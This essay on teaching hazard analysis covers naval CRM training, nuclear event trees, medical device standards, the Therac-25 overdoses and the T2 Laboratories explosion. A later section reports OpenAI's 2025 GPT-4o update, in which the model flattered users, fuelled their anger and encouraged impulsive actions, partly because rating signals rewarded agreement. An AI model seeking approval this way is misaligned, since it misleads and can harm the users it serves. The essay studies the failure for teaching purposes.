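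*Does crew resource management training work?* (2006) reviewed 28 published evaluations from aviation, medicine, offshore oil, shipping and nuclear power. Trainees generally liked the training. Results for learning and behaviour were mixed across and within industries, and the reviewers could not tell whether the training had made anyone safer.

O'Connor, Jones and colleagues (2012), in *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme*, then looked at the Navy's programme on three of the four levels. For reactions, the 51,570 survey responses from 2000 to 2008 were positive on average, though fighter crews, especially their senior officers, were less convinced in the early years. For learning, 172 knowledge tests and more than 500 attitude questionnaires showed that aviators generally knew the material and strongly favoured open communication. But the training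 had evidently not persuaded them that stress affected them too, since they tended to think they were as effective in an emergency as in normal flight, while recognising that other people were not.

The researchers examined all 238 of the most serious helicopter and tactical jet mishaps from 1997 to 2007, which were those that killed or permanently disabled someone, destroyed the aircraft or cost more than a million dollars. To test whether the yearly numbers varied more than chance would produce at a constant rate, they compared the spread with that of 10,000 simulated sets of yearly figures. The result was not significant for either type of aircraft, whether they counted all mishaps (p = 0.63 for jets and 0.11 for helicopters) or only those involving a CRM failure (p = 0.22 for jets and 0.09 for helicopters).

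The flat accident rate does not prove that the training is ineffective. The Navy had been giving the training for years before 1997, and it last systematically updated the curriculum in 1999. We would expect a flat rate whether the training prevented the same share of accidents every year or never prevented any. The test also had no untrained comparison group, because every naval aviator must take the course. O'Connor and colleagues thought that withholding it from some squadrons would be unethical, given the earlier evidence in its favour.

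There were also only about nine serious helicopter mishaps a year. Suppose the true rate had fallen steadily from 12 a year to six while flying hours stayed the same. By a rough calculation, a test of this kind would have missed the improvement about three times in four. Even in an organisation as large as the US Navy, accidents are too rare to show within a decade whether a training programme works. A university with 50 students a year could not measure its teaching this way.

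Crew coordination failures contributed to 45 per cent of major naval mishaps from 1986 to 1990, 56 per cent from 1990 to 1996 and 69 per cent in the newer data. This rise does not necessarily count against CRM, because the figures are shares of all mishaps. If better engines and maintenance prevent mechanical accidents, the human share rises even if crews make no more mistakes than before. Investigators who have taken CRM courses themselves may also be quicker to recognise a CRM failure.

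The Navy study did not measure behaviour, which O'Connor and colleagues call a weakness. They point to five earlier studies in which naval aviators used more crew resource management (CRM) skills immediately after training. It is less clear whether the skills last, since studies of civilian pilots found that attitudes slipped back over time. O'Connor and colleagues recommend that the Navy adopt something like NOTECHS, a European system that gives instructors a list of observable behaviours to rate in the cockpit. Instructors could then rate whether a co-pilot questioned a doubtful instruction, which is closer to what matters than questionnaire answers about whether co-pilots should.

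Hospitals have copied CRM, and the evidence for it there has similar gaps. O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh (2014), in *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training*, pooled studies from acute care and called for more precise outcome measures and for studies that follow people over time in several hospitals. Some individual results are encouraging. *Learning from safety incidents in high-reliability organizations*, a review of methods that healthcare might borrow, describes a New Zealand study in which flight attendants and pilots solved in-flight emergencies together. A questionnaire suggested that they understood each other's roles better afterwards. That format would be easy to try with students who will later work in separate teams, such as those who train a model and those who build a product around it.

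### What simulators add

Airline training depends heavily on simulators. Myers, Starr and Mullins note in *Flight Simulator Fidelity, Training Transfer, and the Role of Instructors* that a pilot can now qualify on a passenger jet almost entirely in a simulator, and may first fly the real aircraft with paying passengers on board. Simulators let pilots practise responding to an engine fire or a failed sensor without endangering anyone, and the instructor can stop and repeat the exercise.

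A common way to measure the benefit is the transfer effectiveness ratio, which compares the hours that trainees save in the aircraft with the hours they spend in the simulator:

Transfer effectiveness ratio = (aircraft hours without simulator training − aircraft hours with it) ÷ simulator hours

Guthridge (2025), in *Quantifying the Transfer Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Simulator Pre-Training Program*, used the ratio of flight hours saved to simulator hours completed to study student pilots who had not yet flown solo. For example, if students normally need 20 hours in the air to reach a standard, but only 15 after ten hours in a simulator, the ratio is (20 − 15) ÷ 10 = 0.5, so each simulator hour replaces half an hour of flying. Students who first went through a guided simulator programme needed fewer flight hours, ground training hours and days. The study is useful because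 it measured performance on the real task, but it shows only that the students learned faster, not whether they later had fewer accidents.

More realism does not necessarily mean better training. The US Army Research Institute found no scientific support for the widespread belief that a helicopter simulator must replicate the aircraft to be effective. Few experiments test trainees in a real aircraft after simulator training. Pooled results from seven studies of aeroplane pilots show that training in a moving simulator rather than a fixed one had a small benefit, about 0.16 standard deviations. For a university, a cheap exercise may therefore work nearly as well as an expensive one if it makes students take the right decisions.

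Scenario-based training seems to help pilots. *Pilot Training Modalities in Aviation*, a review by Szawranskyj and Choudhury of 22 studies from 2015 to 2024, found that simulation and scenario-based training improved situational awareness, hazard recognition and decisions under stress. Of these skills, hazard recognition is the closest to what a hazard analysis course teaches, although a pilot has to recognise a hazard in seconds and an analyst has weeks.

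### Nuclear power: following an accident forwards

Nuclear engineering students learn to ask how likely an accident is, as well as how it could happen. The usual method is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which describes risk by what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be (Denman, *Nuclear News*, 2021). Students at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm study the same questions in *Nuclear Power Safety*, a master's-level course on how reactors fail and how engineers prevent those failures.

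A PRA starts from an initiating event, something that disturbs the plant and calls for a response, such as a burst pipe or the loss of the electricity grid. (A reactor that has shut down still produces heat for days, so the pumps that cool it need power.) From there the analyst draws an event tree, which follows the accident forwards and branches each time a safety system or the crew could succeed or fail. This is a simplified example with invented numbers:

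```
Plant loses the grid (0.05 a year)
  |-- Diesel generators start ................. core safe
  |-- Diesel generators fail (0.005)
       |-- Steam-driven pump fails (0.05) ..... core damage
       |-- Steam-driven pump works
            |-- Power back in time ............ core safe
            |-- Power not back in time (0.2) .. core damage
```

The steam-driven pump can cool the core without the grid, but only until the batteries that control it run down. To get the frequency of each path, students multiply along the branches:

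Generators and pump both fail: 0.05 × 0.005 × 0.05 = 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ a year

Generators fail, pump works, power comes back too late: 0.05 × 0.005 × 0.95 × 0.2 = 4.75 × 10⁻⁵ a year

Together they give a core damage frequency of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per year, or about once in 17,000 years of operation. Nearly 80 per cent of this comes from the path in which the pump works, so restoring power sooner or fitting bigger batteries would reduce the risk more than fitting a better pump.

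The numbers at the branches come from fault trees. The 0.005 for the generators, for example, would come from a tree with "no generator supplies power" at the top and possible causes underneath, such as bad fuel, a flat starter battery or a maintenance error.

Like the fault tree for the infusion pump, this event tree can hide a common cause failure. Suppose that once in 1,000 years a flood cuts the grid connection and disables the generators and switchgear, so that nobody can restore power in time. That adds 10⁻³ a year to the core damage frequency, making core damage almost 18 times as likely. Something like this happened at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, when an earthquake cut off the grid and the tsunami that followed flooded generators and electrical equipment. A PRA that leaves out an important branch can be badly wrong even if its arithmetic is correct.

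Partly for that reason, nuclear courses also teach deterministic analysis. Students take a prescribed accident, such as a break in the largest cooling pipe, and check under pessimistic assumptions that the plant would survive it, regardless of how likely the accident is. KTH's course covers the basics of both approaches, along with severe accidents, emergency procedures and containment. By the end, students should be able to make a first assessment of a threat to one of the plant's safety barriers. Half the credits are for a letter-graded exam and half for a pass/fail seminar.

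Demand from employers and regulators influences what gets taught. Zahra Mohaghegh, who directs a risk analysis laboratory at the University of Illinois, argues for more PRA teaching because the industry needs more risk analysts. In *Lighting the path for next-generation PRA leaders in nuclear engineering*, Mohaghegh (2021) hopes that the next generation can bring about an era "void of technological accidents". This goes much further than Pendley and Saleh's small step towards prevention, and it is a strange hope to attach to PRA, which never estimates risk as zero.

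### Can a course grade safety culture?

KTH lists safety culture, regulation and operating experience among its topics. The concept of safety culture is straightforward to teach, but it is harder to assess whether students have adopted its values, since a student can define the term correctly in an exam and still hide a mistake.

In *Design of a project-based active cooperative course*, Al-Bahi and Soliman (2015) observed that nuclear programmes tested what students knew about safety culture, whereas nuclear organisations judged it by watching how people worked. They tried to address this with a course at King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia. Teams of students work on open-ended problems, and instructors assess how they behave, including whether they are transparent, respect confidentiality and follow good practice. For example, an instructor might note whether a team that finds an error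 in its own calculation a day before the deadline reports it.

This comes closer to Kirkpatrick's third level than most university teaching does. But students know the instructor is watching and will grade them, and someone who reports an error for marks may not report one when it would delay a launch and annoy a manager. Lecturers could reduce the problem by rewarding reports of errors and never penalising the errors themselves, but only a follow-up at work would show whether the habit survives. Al-Bahi and Soliman present a course design and a method of assessment, but do not answer that question.

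Fukushima made the subject more urgent. Investigators concluded that some measures that would have helped, such as making the reactor buildings more watertight, were technically simple. The industry had thought it didn't need to expect a tsunami of that size, and had paid too little attention to outsiders who were worried about one. Better knowledge of reactor physics would not have corrected these mistakes.

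Proposals for reforming nuclear education followed. One was to standardise the technical core and publish curricula, so that universities in different countries could check one another's teaching. Another was to teach more social science and history, including the industry's scandals and failed projects, and to evaluate lecturers as well as students. At a week-long summer school on the accident in 2011, organisers gave nuclear engineering students lectures on reactors and radiation, then brought in social scientists and had the students discuss questions without clear answers, which frustrated some of them. American participants admitted they had never read their profession's code of ethics.

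The idea was not new, however. The University of Tokyo had started a programme in 2007 that combined nuclear engineering with law, non-proliferation and the relationship between technology and society, and it was still running when the tsunami hit. The programme was only four years old, so its graduates were unlikely to be running Japan's power stations, and the disaster doesn't show that such teaching is useless. It does suggest that a new course takes a long time to influence an industry, and that senior people may need the teaching more than students do.

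Reactor operators get much more practice than the engineers who analyse reactors. In the US, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each operator individually. Candidates take a written exam and an operating test, which includes handling faults on a simulator of their plant's control room. A licence lasts six years, during which operators must keep training, take an operating test every year and pass another written exam at least every two years. The PRA also accounts for their performance. In the event tree above, the chance that power returns too late depends partly on how well the crew has rehearsed.

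### Medical device software: starting from the regulations

Medical software courses often teach hazard analysis because manufacturers cannot sell their products without it. At the Polytechnic University of Turin, Giordano, Rosati and colleagues built a syllabus around the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which requires manufacturers to show that their software is safe and that it works (*Key Aspects to Teach Medical Device Software Certification*, 2022). Students learn a four-phase risk analysis.

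In the first phase, students list hazards, starting from the examples in ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, and adding any that are specific to their product. Heat is an obvious hazard for the software in an infant incubator, which reads a temperature probe taped to the baby's skin and turns the heater up or down. ISO 14971 uses "hazard" to mean a source of harm, such as heat or electricity, and calls the dangerous state of the system a "hazardous situation", whereas STPA calls that state a hazard.

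In the second phase, students trace each hazard through a chain of events to an injury. In one chain, the probe comes loose and measures the air, which is cooler than skin (hazardous situation). The software increases the heat, and the baby overheats (adverse event). The baby suffers brain damage or dies (damage). In the third phase, students estimate the risk of each chain and decide whether it is acceptable.

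If the risk isn't acceptable, the fourth phase is to add controls and assess the risk again. Giordano and colleagues distinguish prevention from protection. Software that stops adding heat when the temperature reading drops faster than a body can cool would be prevention, and a separate thermostat that cuts the heater off at a fixed air temperature would be protection. The second assessment is needed because controls can create new risks. For example, a cut-off that trips too easily could leave a premature baby cold.

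Students in Turin also learn to show that software is effective, which few programming courses teach. They search the medical literature systematically for similar products and combine the published results in a meta-analysis. They compare the output of software that detects disease with a reference diagnosis. If the software advises doctors, they compare care with and without it, since good advice is of little use if doctors ignore it. The syllabus also covers requirements, test plans and clinical trials. Giordano and colleagues describe the course content but give no results from students.

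A syllabus tied to standards can go out of date. The Turin syllabus refers to the 2009 edition of ISO 14971, although a new edition had come out in 2019. Students who learn why each phase exists will adapt to the next edition more easily than those who memorize the tables.

The other standard that students meet is IEC 62304, which covers medical software from planning to maintenance. As amended in 2015, it puts software in safety class A if a failure could not lead to an unacceptable risk of injury, class B if it could but the injury would not be serious, and class C if the injury could be serious or fatal. Developers have to document more of their design and testing for higher classes. When they assign the class, they assume that the probability of a software failure is 1. The fault tree for the infusion pump gave a software error a probability of one in 10,000. A reviewer working from IEC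 62304 would ask where that number came from and would not use it to classify the software.

Papademetris, Quraishi and Licholai turned handouts from a course taught at Yale between 2017 and 2021 into a textbook, *Introduction to Medical Software*. It covers risk management in its own chapter and again in the chapters on requirements and design, using software that guides brain surgeons as a running example. Returning to the subject makes it harder for students to treat the hazard analysis as a form to fill in at the end. Papademetris and colleagues write that, in their experience, university courses leave graduates badly prepared for work in this field. They also think that the opacity of machine learning makes a careful process more important.

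Computer science departments can teach this material too. Iowa State University's *Software System Safety* (2025) is an elective in hazard analysis, safety requirements, design and testing, with Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* as the textbook. Dhiman, who took the undergraduate version, describes some of the exercises in *COMS415*. The class drew fault trees for a machine that treats patients with focused radiation, checked the Mars Polar Lander's software with tools that examine code without running it, and worked out how to test surgical systems that seemed untestable.

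In another exercise, Dhiman analysed the thermostat of an infant incubator with a version of FMEA for software. The usual way to do this is to make two tables, which give students something to put in the "failure mode" column for a program that never breaks. A data table takes each value the program uses and asks what would happen if it were missing, wrong, late or duplicated. An event table takes each action and asks what would happen if the program left it out, did it wrongly, did it at the wrong time or stopped halfway. A few invented rows show how it works:

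| Table | Item | What goes wrong | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Skin temperature | Missing | Software reads the gap as zero and heats at full power |
| Data | Skin temperature | Late | Software keeps heating after the baby is warm enough |
| Event | Switch heater off | Left out | Baby overheats |
| Event | Sound alarm | Wrong time | Nurse arrives after the injury |

The prompts are mechanical, which helps beginners. A student with no medical knowledge can get as far as "the temperature is missing" and then find out what the code does in that case. The method would not help much with a reading that arrives on time and looks plausible but is wrong because the probe has slipped, unless the student also thinks about the nurse, the tape and the baby as well as the code.

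### What the fields share and where they differ

Before any accident happens, students in each field have to explain in writing how a particular system, such as an incubator or a power grid, could hurt someone. They consider people as well as machinery, and they are supposed to change the design based on what they find. A programming assignment with automated tests does not require this kind of analysis.

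The fields disagree most about how far to rely on probabilities. Nuclear engineers multiply them to decide which improvements are worth paying for. Medical software developers also estimate risks, but the standard they follow treats any estimate of how often software fails as unreliable. Leveson's students learn the older, quantitative methods and their limitations, then spend most of their time on a method that produces no probabilities. The fields differ partly because they have different data. Pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to count the failures, whereas a software error happens every time certain conditions occur, and nobody knows how often they will.

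The courses also differ in what sustains them. A lecturer can justify a medical device course by citing a regulation, and a nuclear course by citing regulators and employers who need analysts. No degree requirement or rule supported Leveson's course, which depended on her reputation and on students telling their friends. A similar course in computer science would probably be in the same position, at least at first, and might disappear when its lecturer leaves.

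The largest difference is between university teaching and job training. A naval aviator repeats crew training every year while an instructor watches, and a reactor operator who fails the test cannot keep operating the reactor. A university student usually does one hazard analysis for a grade and does not repeat the exercise. Researchers have found that airline pilots' attitudes to crew resource management (CRM) worsen over time even with yearly training, so the effects of a single semester are unlikely to last a whole career.

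## What do students learn from studying past accidents?

Leveson and other engineering lecturers open their courses with a past accident. Pendley and Saleh go further and argue that engineering students in every discipline should spend a semester on how accidents happen and how to prevent them.

Building codes and safety regulations already preserve many lessons from past accidents, but Pendley and Saleh want graduates to remember those lessons too, as a backup to the written rules. A graduate who knows which accident led to a rule can defend it when a manager wants to drop it, and can ask for precautions that no law requires. Pendley and Saleh also expect students to work better across disciplines. Engineers sometimes assume that someone else is dealing with a risk, and a designer who has studied the accidents this can lead to should be more willing to check with operators and managers.

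The most ambitious hope for studying past accidents is that students will get into the habit of imagining new failures. This hope is based on ideas from psychology, not on results from students. Someone who knows why the Tacoma Narrows bridge fell will probably think about wind, but may be no better at foreseeing a kind of failure nobody has seen yet.

Pendley and Saleh concentrate on system accidents, which come from interactions among technology, people and organisations rather than from one broken part. Two features distinguish them. Their causes build up over time, sometimes long before the event that triggers the accident ("temporal depth of causality"), and many people contribute, most of them far away when it happens ("diversity of agency"). By contrast, someone who trips over their own toolbox is both the cause and the victim. The chemotherapy overdose in Canada had both features,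 since the people who designed the pump and the label had contributed to it before the patient arrived.

The course at Georgia Tech starts with six case studies: the Piper Alpha oil platform, the space shuttle Challenger, a coal mine disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, a pair of airline accidents, and the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine. Students get the material a week ahead, and one of them opens the discussion. The class works out how the accident unfolded, what caused it, what else contributed, and how someone could have prevented it. Each case takes an hour or two.

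The next four hours cover defence in depth, the principle that safety should never rely on a single barrier. Some barriers prevent the first event, some stop it from escalating, and others limit the harm. On an oil platform, these might be a procedure for isolating a pump under repair, gas detectors that shut the plant down, and a wall that contains an explosion. Students have just discussed six accidents, so they can look for the missing barriers in each. Risk analysis, including fault trees and a version of FMEA, takes another six to eight hours. Students also write a two-page critique of every assigned article and a term paper on a subject they choose.

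In anonymous surveys, students rated the course highly and described the case studies as "eye openers". Some wanted more cases, some wanted fewer, and some wanted more probability. Pendley and Saleh admit that the course was too new for them to know whether students would apply its lessons elsewhere. They also had not yet found room to cover the role of software in accidents, which is an odd gap for a course that included the Therac-25.

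### Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and three died as a result. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. The case suits computer science students because they can study it at several levels, from a few lines of code to the company's conduct.

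The machine had two modes. In electron mode it produced a fairly weak beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. In X-ray mode the beam current was about 100 times as high, but the beam struck a target that turned it into X-rays, and a filter absorbed much of the energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. The main hazard was that the beam could fire at X-ray strength with the turntable in the wrong position.

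On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, then moved the cursor up and changed it to "e" for electron. She was fast, and finished the correction within eight seconds. Two parts of the program, which ran at the same time, then acted on different versions of what she had typed:

```
Operator                               Software
Types "x", reaches the bottom line     Task A loads the X-ray settings and starts

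setting magnets, which takes about 8 seconds
Moves up and changes "x" to "e"        Task B sets the turntable for electrons
Returns to the bottom line             Task A finishes without detecting the change
Sees "beam ready"                      X-ray settings, electron turntable
```

Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which event happens first. Task A checked for edits, but a coding mistake made it stop checking early in the eight seconds.

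When the operator turned on the beam, the machine paused and displayed "Malfunction 54", which her manual did not explain. It also showed a dose far below the prescribed one, because the beam had overwhelmed the detector. The machine often paused for harmless reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the patient received a second burst as he got up to find help. She could not see or hear him, because the video display was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. Later simulations put his dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180, and he died five months later.

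Students can learn from this case why ordinary testing misses some errors. AECL's engineers spent a day on the machine without reproducing the malfunction. After a second patient at Tyler received an overdose three weeks later, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the malfunction, and found that it depended on typing speed. A tester who entered data slowly would never have seen the malfunction, which became more likely as operators got faster with practice.

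AECL left many of the hardware protections in an earlier model, the Therac-20, out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. The Therac-20 had the same software error, but separate circuits kept the beam off when its settings were unsafe. At the University of Chicago, a physicist noticed that the Therac-20's fuses and breakers tripped up to three times a week whenever new students began using it, then stopped tripping for months. The beginners were editing their entries in unusual ways and triggering the error, which only stopped the machine. Students who know fault trees can draw the effect of leaving out the circuits. The tree loses an AND gate, so a software error can cause an overdose by itself.

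This also explains what was wrong with reusing the code. AECL based the Therac-25's software on routines from the Therac-6 and reused others from the Therac-20. Years of use on the older machines were weak evidence that the code would be safe on a machine with fewer protections. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not even know that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines. Before reusing a component, a student should therefore find out what protected people in the earlier system when the component failed.

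In 1983, AECL used a fault tree to analyze the safety of its Therac-25 radiation therapy machine. It left out programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them, and gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ without justification. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL suspected a faulty switch. It could not reproduce the fault but improved the switch anyway, and claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. When a patient at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, developed a strange burn a few months later, staff relied on that figure and did not believe that the machine could be responsible.

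AECL also dismissed reports from hospitals. The physicist at the site of the first accident, in Georgia, asked whether the machine could deliver a beam without spreading it, and AECL's engineers said no. In February 1986, the company told Yakima that the machine could not have caused the burn and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. By then, AECL knew about the accident in Hamilton, and the patient in Georgia had already sued. Canadian regulators asked AECL to make certain faults stop the treatment completely, but it still let operators continue after a fault and only cut the number of times they could do so from five to three. Hospitals learned of the accidents mainly from one another, since the law at the time required manufacturers but not hospitals to report injuries to the FDA.

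Correcting the race condition would not have prevented the overdose that a second patient at Yakima received in January 1987, which had a different cause. The program added one to a one-byte flag variable on every pass, so on every 256th pass the flag returned to zero and the software skipped its check of the turntable. Leveson concludes in *Medical Devices* that fixing each flaw as it appeared did not make the machine safe. This may be the most useful lesson of the case for students who are used to closing one bug report at a time.

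Lecturers sometimes leave out some layers of an accident. Brown University's *Safety-critical systems*, slides for a software engineering class, lists eight mistakes, including the reused code and the overflowing flag, but not the dismissed reports. It then has students think of ways an electric scooter could fail. Before students learn hazard analysis, another set of slides, *Therac 25*, has them discuss how anyone could have predicted the problems, which gives them a reason to want a method. The slides also call such extreme cases rare. Leveson (2017) disagrees in *The Therac-25*, calling these accidents the first of many and noting that radiation overdoses have continued.

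The Therac-25 case is also unusual because coding errors contributed to the accidents. Leveson and Turner point out that most computer-related accidents come from flawed requirements instead, as with the Mars Polar Lander. A class that studies only the Therac-25 might conclude that better programmers would have prevented the accidents.

### The trouble with knowing the ending

Readers today already know what caused the burn at Yakima, but the hospital's staff had to look for the cause after the manufacturer had assured them that an overdose was impossible. They considered chemotherapy and the slotted trays that shape the beam, and even X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes on her skin. Their investigation was careful, though it can look foolish in hindsight.

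Kerin (2016), in *Accounting for hindsight bias*, argues that most case studies encourage students to judge the people involved unfairly. These studies begin with the outcome. The official report on the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, for example, shows the numbers of dead and injured on its cover, next to a photograph of the damage. Readers then question every decision and tell themselves that they would have known better, which gives them a reason to think that a similar accident could not happen to them. Warning readers about hindsight has a limited effect, because they cannot choose to forget the outcome.

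Butler-Morton and Bodnar (2026), in *Process Safety Judgments*, describe two more problems. When time is short, classes reduce many interacting causes to a simple chain. Case studies also make safety look like the obvious choice, so students get little practice at weighing it against deadlines, budgets and colleagues' feelings. Earlier research they cite found that students expect to put safety first, but often favour relationships or production when they face a realistic situation.

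Butler-Morton and Bodnar compared how chemical engineering students and practising engineers reason about such situations. They analysed answers from 15 practitioners and 12 students. Their abstract gives 17 and 11, and the numbers differ partly because one recruit turned out to be a student on a work placement. Each participant played an engineering manager in five scenarios, chose between two replies and explained the choice aloud. In one scenario, an employee was badly burned while using unfamiliar equipment, and the head of the plant asks how the manager is dealing with it. The manager can answer that they are following protocol or that the employee can have as much time as she needs.

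The researchers kept only what participants said before the interviewer prompted them, which left 128 passages. They removed the names, shuffled the passages and sorted them into three categories from a model of how people acquire skills. "None" meant the speaker could not explain the choice or relied on a rule. "Chosen" meant the speaker picked one consideration, such as safety or a deadline, over others. "Experienced" meant the speaker saw what to do without such a trade-off, often by drawing on past work.

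| | None | Chosen | Experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students (56 passages) | 36% | 45% | 20% |
| Practitioners (72 passages) | 8% | 39% | 53% |

Students often worried about tone. One student rejected the reply about protocol as too harsh and the other reply as too soft. An expert given the same scenario said that if people had followed the protocol and someone still got hurt, the protocol might be at fault and the company should review it. Neither reply suggested this, which is close to what a hazard analysis course tries to teach.

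The gap between the groups is large, but the categories exaggerate it somewhat because drawing on past work counts towards an "experienced" answer, and students have little past work to draw on. Experience also did not consistently predict answers within each group. Students who had done internships gave "none" answers slightly more often than those who had not (38 against 33 per cent), and the four least experienced practitioners gave a higher share of "experienced" answers than the eight experts. Several scenarios, such as whether to have lunch with an employee, have little to do with hazards. The study did not compare students who had studied accidents with students who had not, so it did not test case teaching. It does suggest that graduates need practice making decisions in which safety is one of several pressures.

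Kerin's remedy is to release information in the order in which the people involved received it. The IChemE Safety Centre, part of the Institution of Chemical Engineers in the UK, makes short videos that each recount a real accident without naming it. The videos introduce the plant, the team and the pressures on it, such as money already spent, and include some irrelevant detail because the real team had to deal with that too. Each video stops, usually three times, for the class to make a decision, and then shows what the real team decided. Participants learn which accident it was only at the end.

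Participants often make the same decisions as the people in the real event, which can shock them. Students who have done this understand why a fatal choice seemed reasonable, but they may still need help to see what could have prompted a better one. When Kerin described the method, she had favourable feedback but no measurements of its effect. *Application of case study material in undergraduate learning* (Kerin and Pollock, 2019) describes how University College London adapted the material for second-year students with little exposure to industry.

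A lecturer could treat the Therac-25 the same way, but would have to disguise it because many computer science students will recognise the name. Students might play the Yakima physicist in February 1986. They would know about the striped burn, the heating pad, the two pages of technical reasons why an overdose was impossible, and the cancer patients waiting for treatment. They would decide whether to keep using the machine before hearing about the overdoses in Georgia and Ontario.

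### Learning from AI incidents

Failures of AI systems also recur. Google's software labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015, and Meta's labelled videos of Black men as primates in 2021. In *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness*, Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023) think a major reason is that developers do not know about earlier cases, a view close to Pendley and Saleh's argument about memory. They built a class around the AI Incident Database, a public collection modelled on a US database of aviation accidents. At the time, the database held more than 2,000 reports on over 400 incidents.

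The students were taking an optional course on AI and society at a US research university and had already studied machine learning. They filled in a questionnaire, then had an 80-minute class. Each student was given a page number from 1 to 40 and looked through the ten incidents on that page of the database, so that the class would not all pick recent ones. They chose one incident and noted where the story came from, what kind of application it involved, what the concern was, who was responsible, who was or could have been harmed, and how anyone had dealt with it. In teams of four, they then found an incident from 2019 to 2023 that was not in the database and submitted a report on it. They filled in a second questionnaire within three days.

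Feffer and colleagues found that the exercise gave students a better sense of how large and serious AI harms are. Students also felt more urgently that systems should work safely and companies should be held to account. Before the class they had heard about AI mainly through social media, and afterwards they saw the database as a useful way to keep up. The researchers describe the study as small and say others need to repeat it elsewhere.

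It measured awareness, which they set out to raise, but not skill at finding hazards. Students recorded who was responsible and who was harmed, but unlike Pendley and Saleh's students, they were not asked to explain how the failure happened or what could have prevented it. A lecturer could easily add those questions, but a short news story may not contain the answers.

Companies sometimes publish more. In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, too agreeable, or sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update was released despite these problems.

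OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses on several signals and reinforcing the responses that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer responses that agree with them.

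Before the launch, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style, and they did not identify sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and was researching related problems, but its launch process did not test for it. Its safety tests dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and it used tests of other misbehaviour more to track progress than to block launches. Managers chose the favourable results over the testers' impressions and launched the new version.

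The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. It later called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to block future releases over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, also thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers.

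Students who have studied fault trees can draw a further lesson. OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one measure in its A/B tests, so users' approval helped both to train the update and to judge it. Such ratings are a poor way to find out whether a model seeks approval too much. The infusion pump had the same weakness when its alarm shared the flow sensor.

The case would suit Kerin's method because the decision to launch is easy to stage. Students could be given the test results, the A/B results and the testers' vague concerns, then vote on whether to launch before they learn what happened.

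OpenAI's account has much less detail than a good official accident report, and OpenAI wrote it about itself. It omits the test scores, how many users took part in the A/B test, how many testers had doubts, what exactly they wrote, and who made the final decision. But it appeared four days after the company began withdrawing the update, whereas the official report on Texas City took two years. OpenAI also admits in it that testers had doubts before the launch. Students can learn a good deal from the account about the decision, but less about the technical cause, for which OpenAI gives only an early assessment.

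Leveson points out that the Therac-25 never had an official investigation either. But Leveson and Turner did have sworn testimony from lawsuits and the FDA's correspondence with AECL, in which the agency repeatedly asked for missing details and a proper test plan. They could compare AECL's assurances to Yakima with the date of the Georgia lawsuit. Readers who have only OpenAI's account cannot check it in this way. A lecturer could assign students to list the documents and data they would request before accepting OpenAI's explanation.

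## How did chemical engineering make safety a required subject, and has computing followed?

Unlike the Therac-25 accidents, a 2007 explosion at a small chemical plant in Florida led to an official investigation, and the investigators considered what the plant's owners had learned at university. Within four years, accredited chemical engineering degrees in the US had to cover the hazards of chemical processes. Accredited computer science degrees still do not have to cover any hazards, and two studies suggest that most students know little about them.

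### The explosion at T2 Laboratories

T2 Laboratories, a company with 12 employees, made a petrol additive in Jacksonville. On 19 December 2007 its reactor burst, and the contents exploded with the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT. The explosion killed four people, including one of the two owners, and injured 32, most of whom worked at nearby businesses. The Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, concluded in *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) that the likely cause was a loss of cooling.

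Workers had loaded the reactor with sodium metal, a raw material and a solvent, then heated it until the sodium melted and reacted with the raw material. This reaction gives off heat, so the operator then had to cool the reactor with water. T2 normally ran this step at about 177°C, only about 22 degrees below the temperature at which the sodium also reacts with the solvent, far more violently, and can cause an explosion. The cooling system had no backup, so in a fault tree for the explosion, one stuck water valve would have been a minimal cut set by itself.

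The reactor had a rupture disk, a plate that bursts to release pressure before the vessel itself bursts. T2 had sized the disk for the gas that normal production gives off, without considering an emergency. The board calculated that a disk set to burst at a much lower pressure would probably have vented the reactor during the first reaction and prevented the second.

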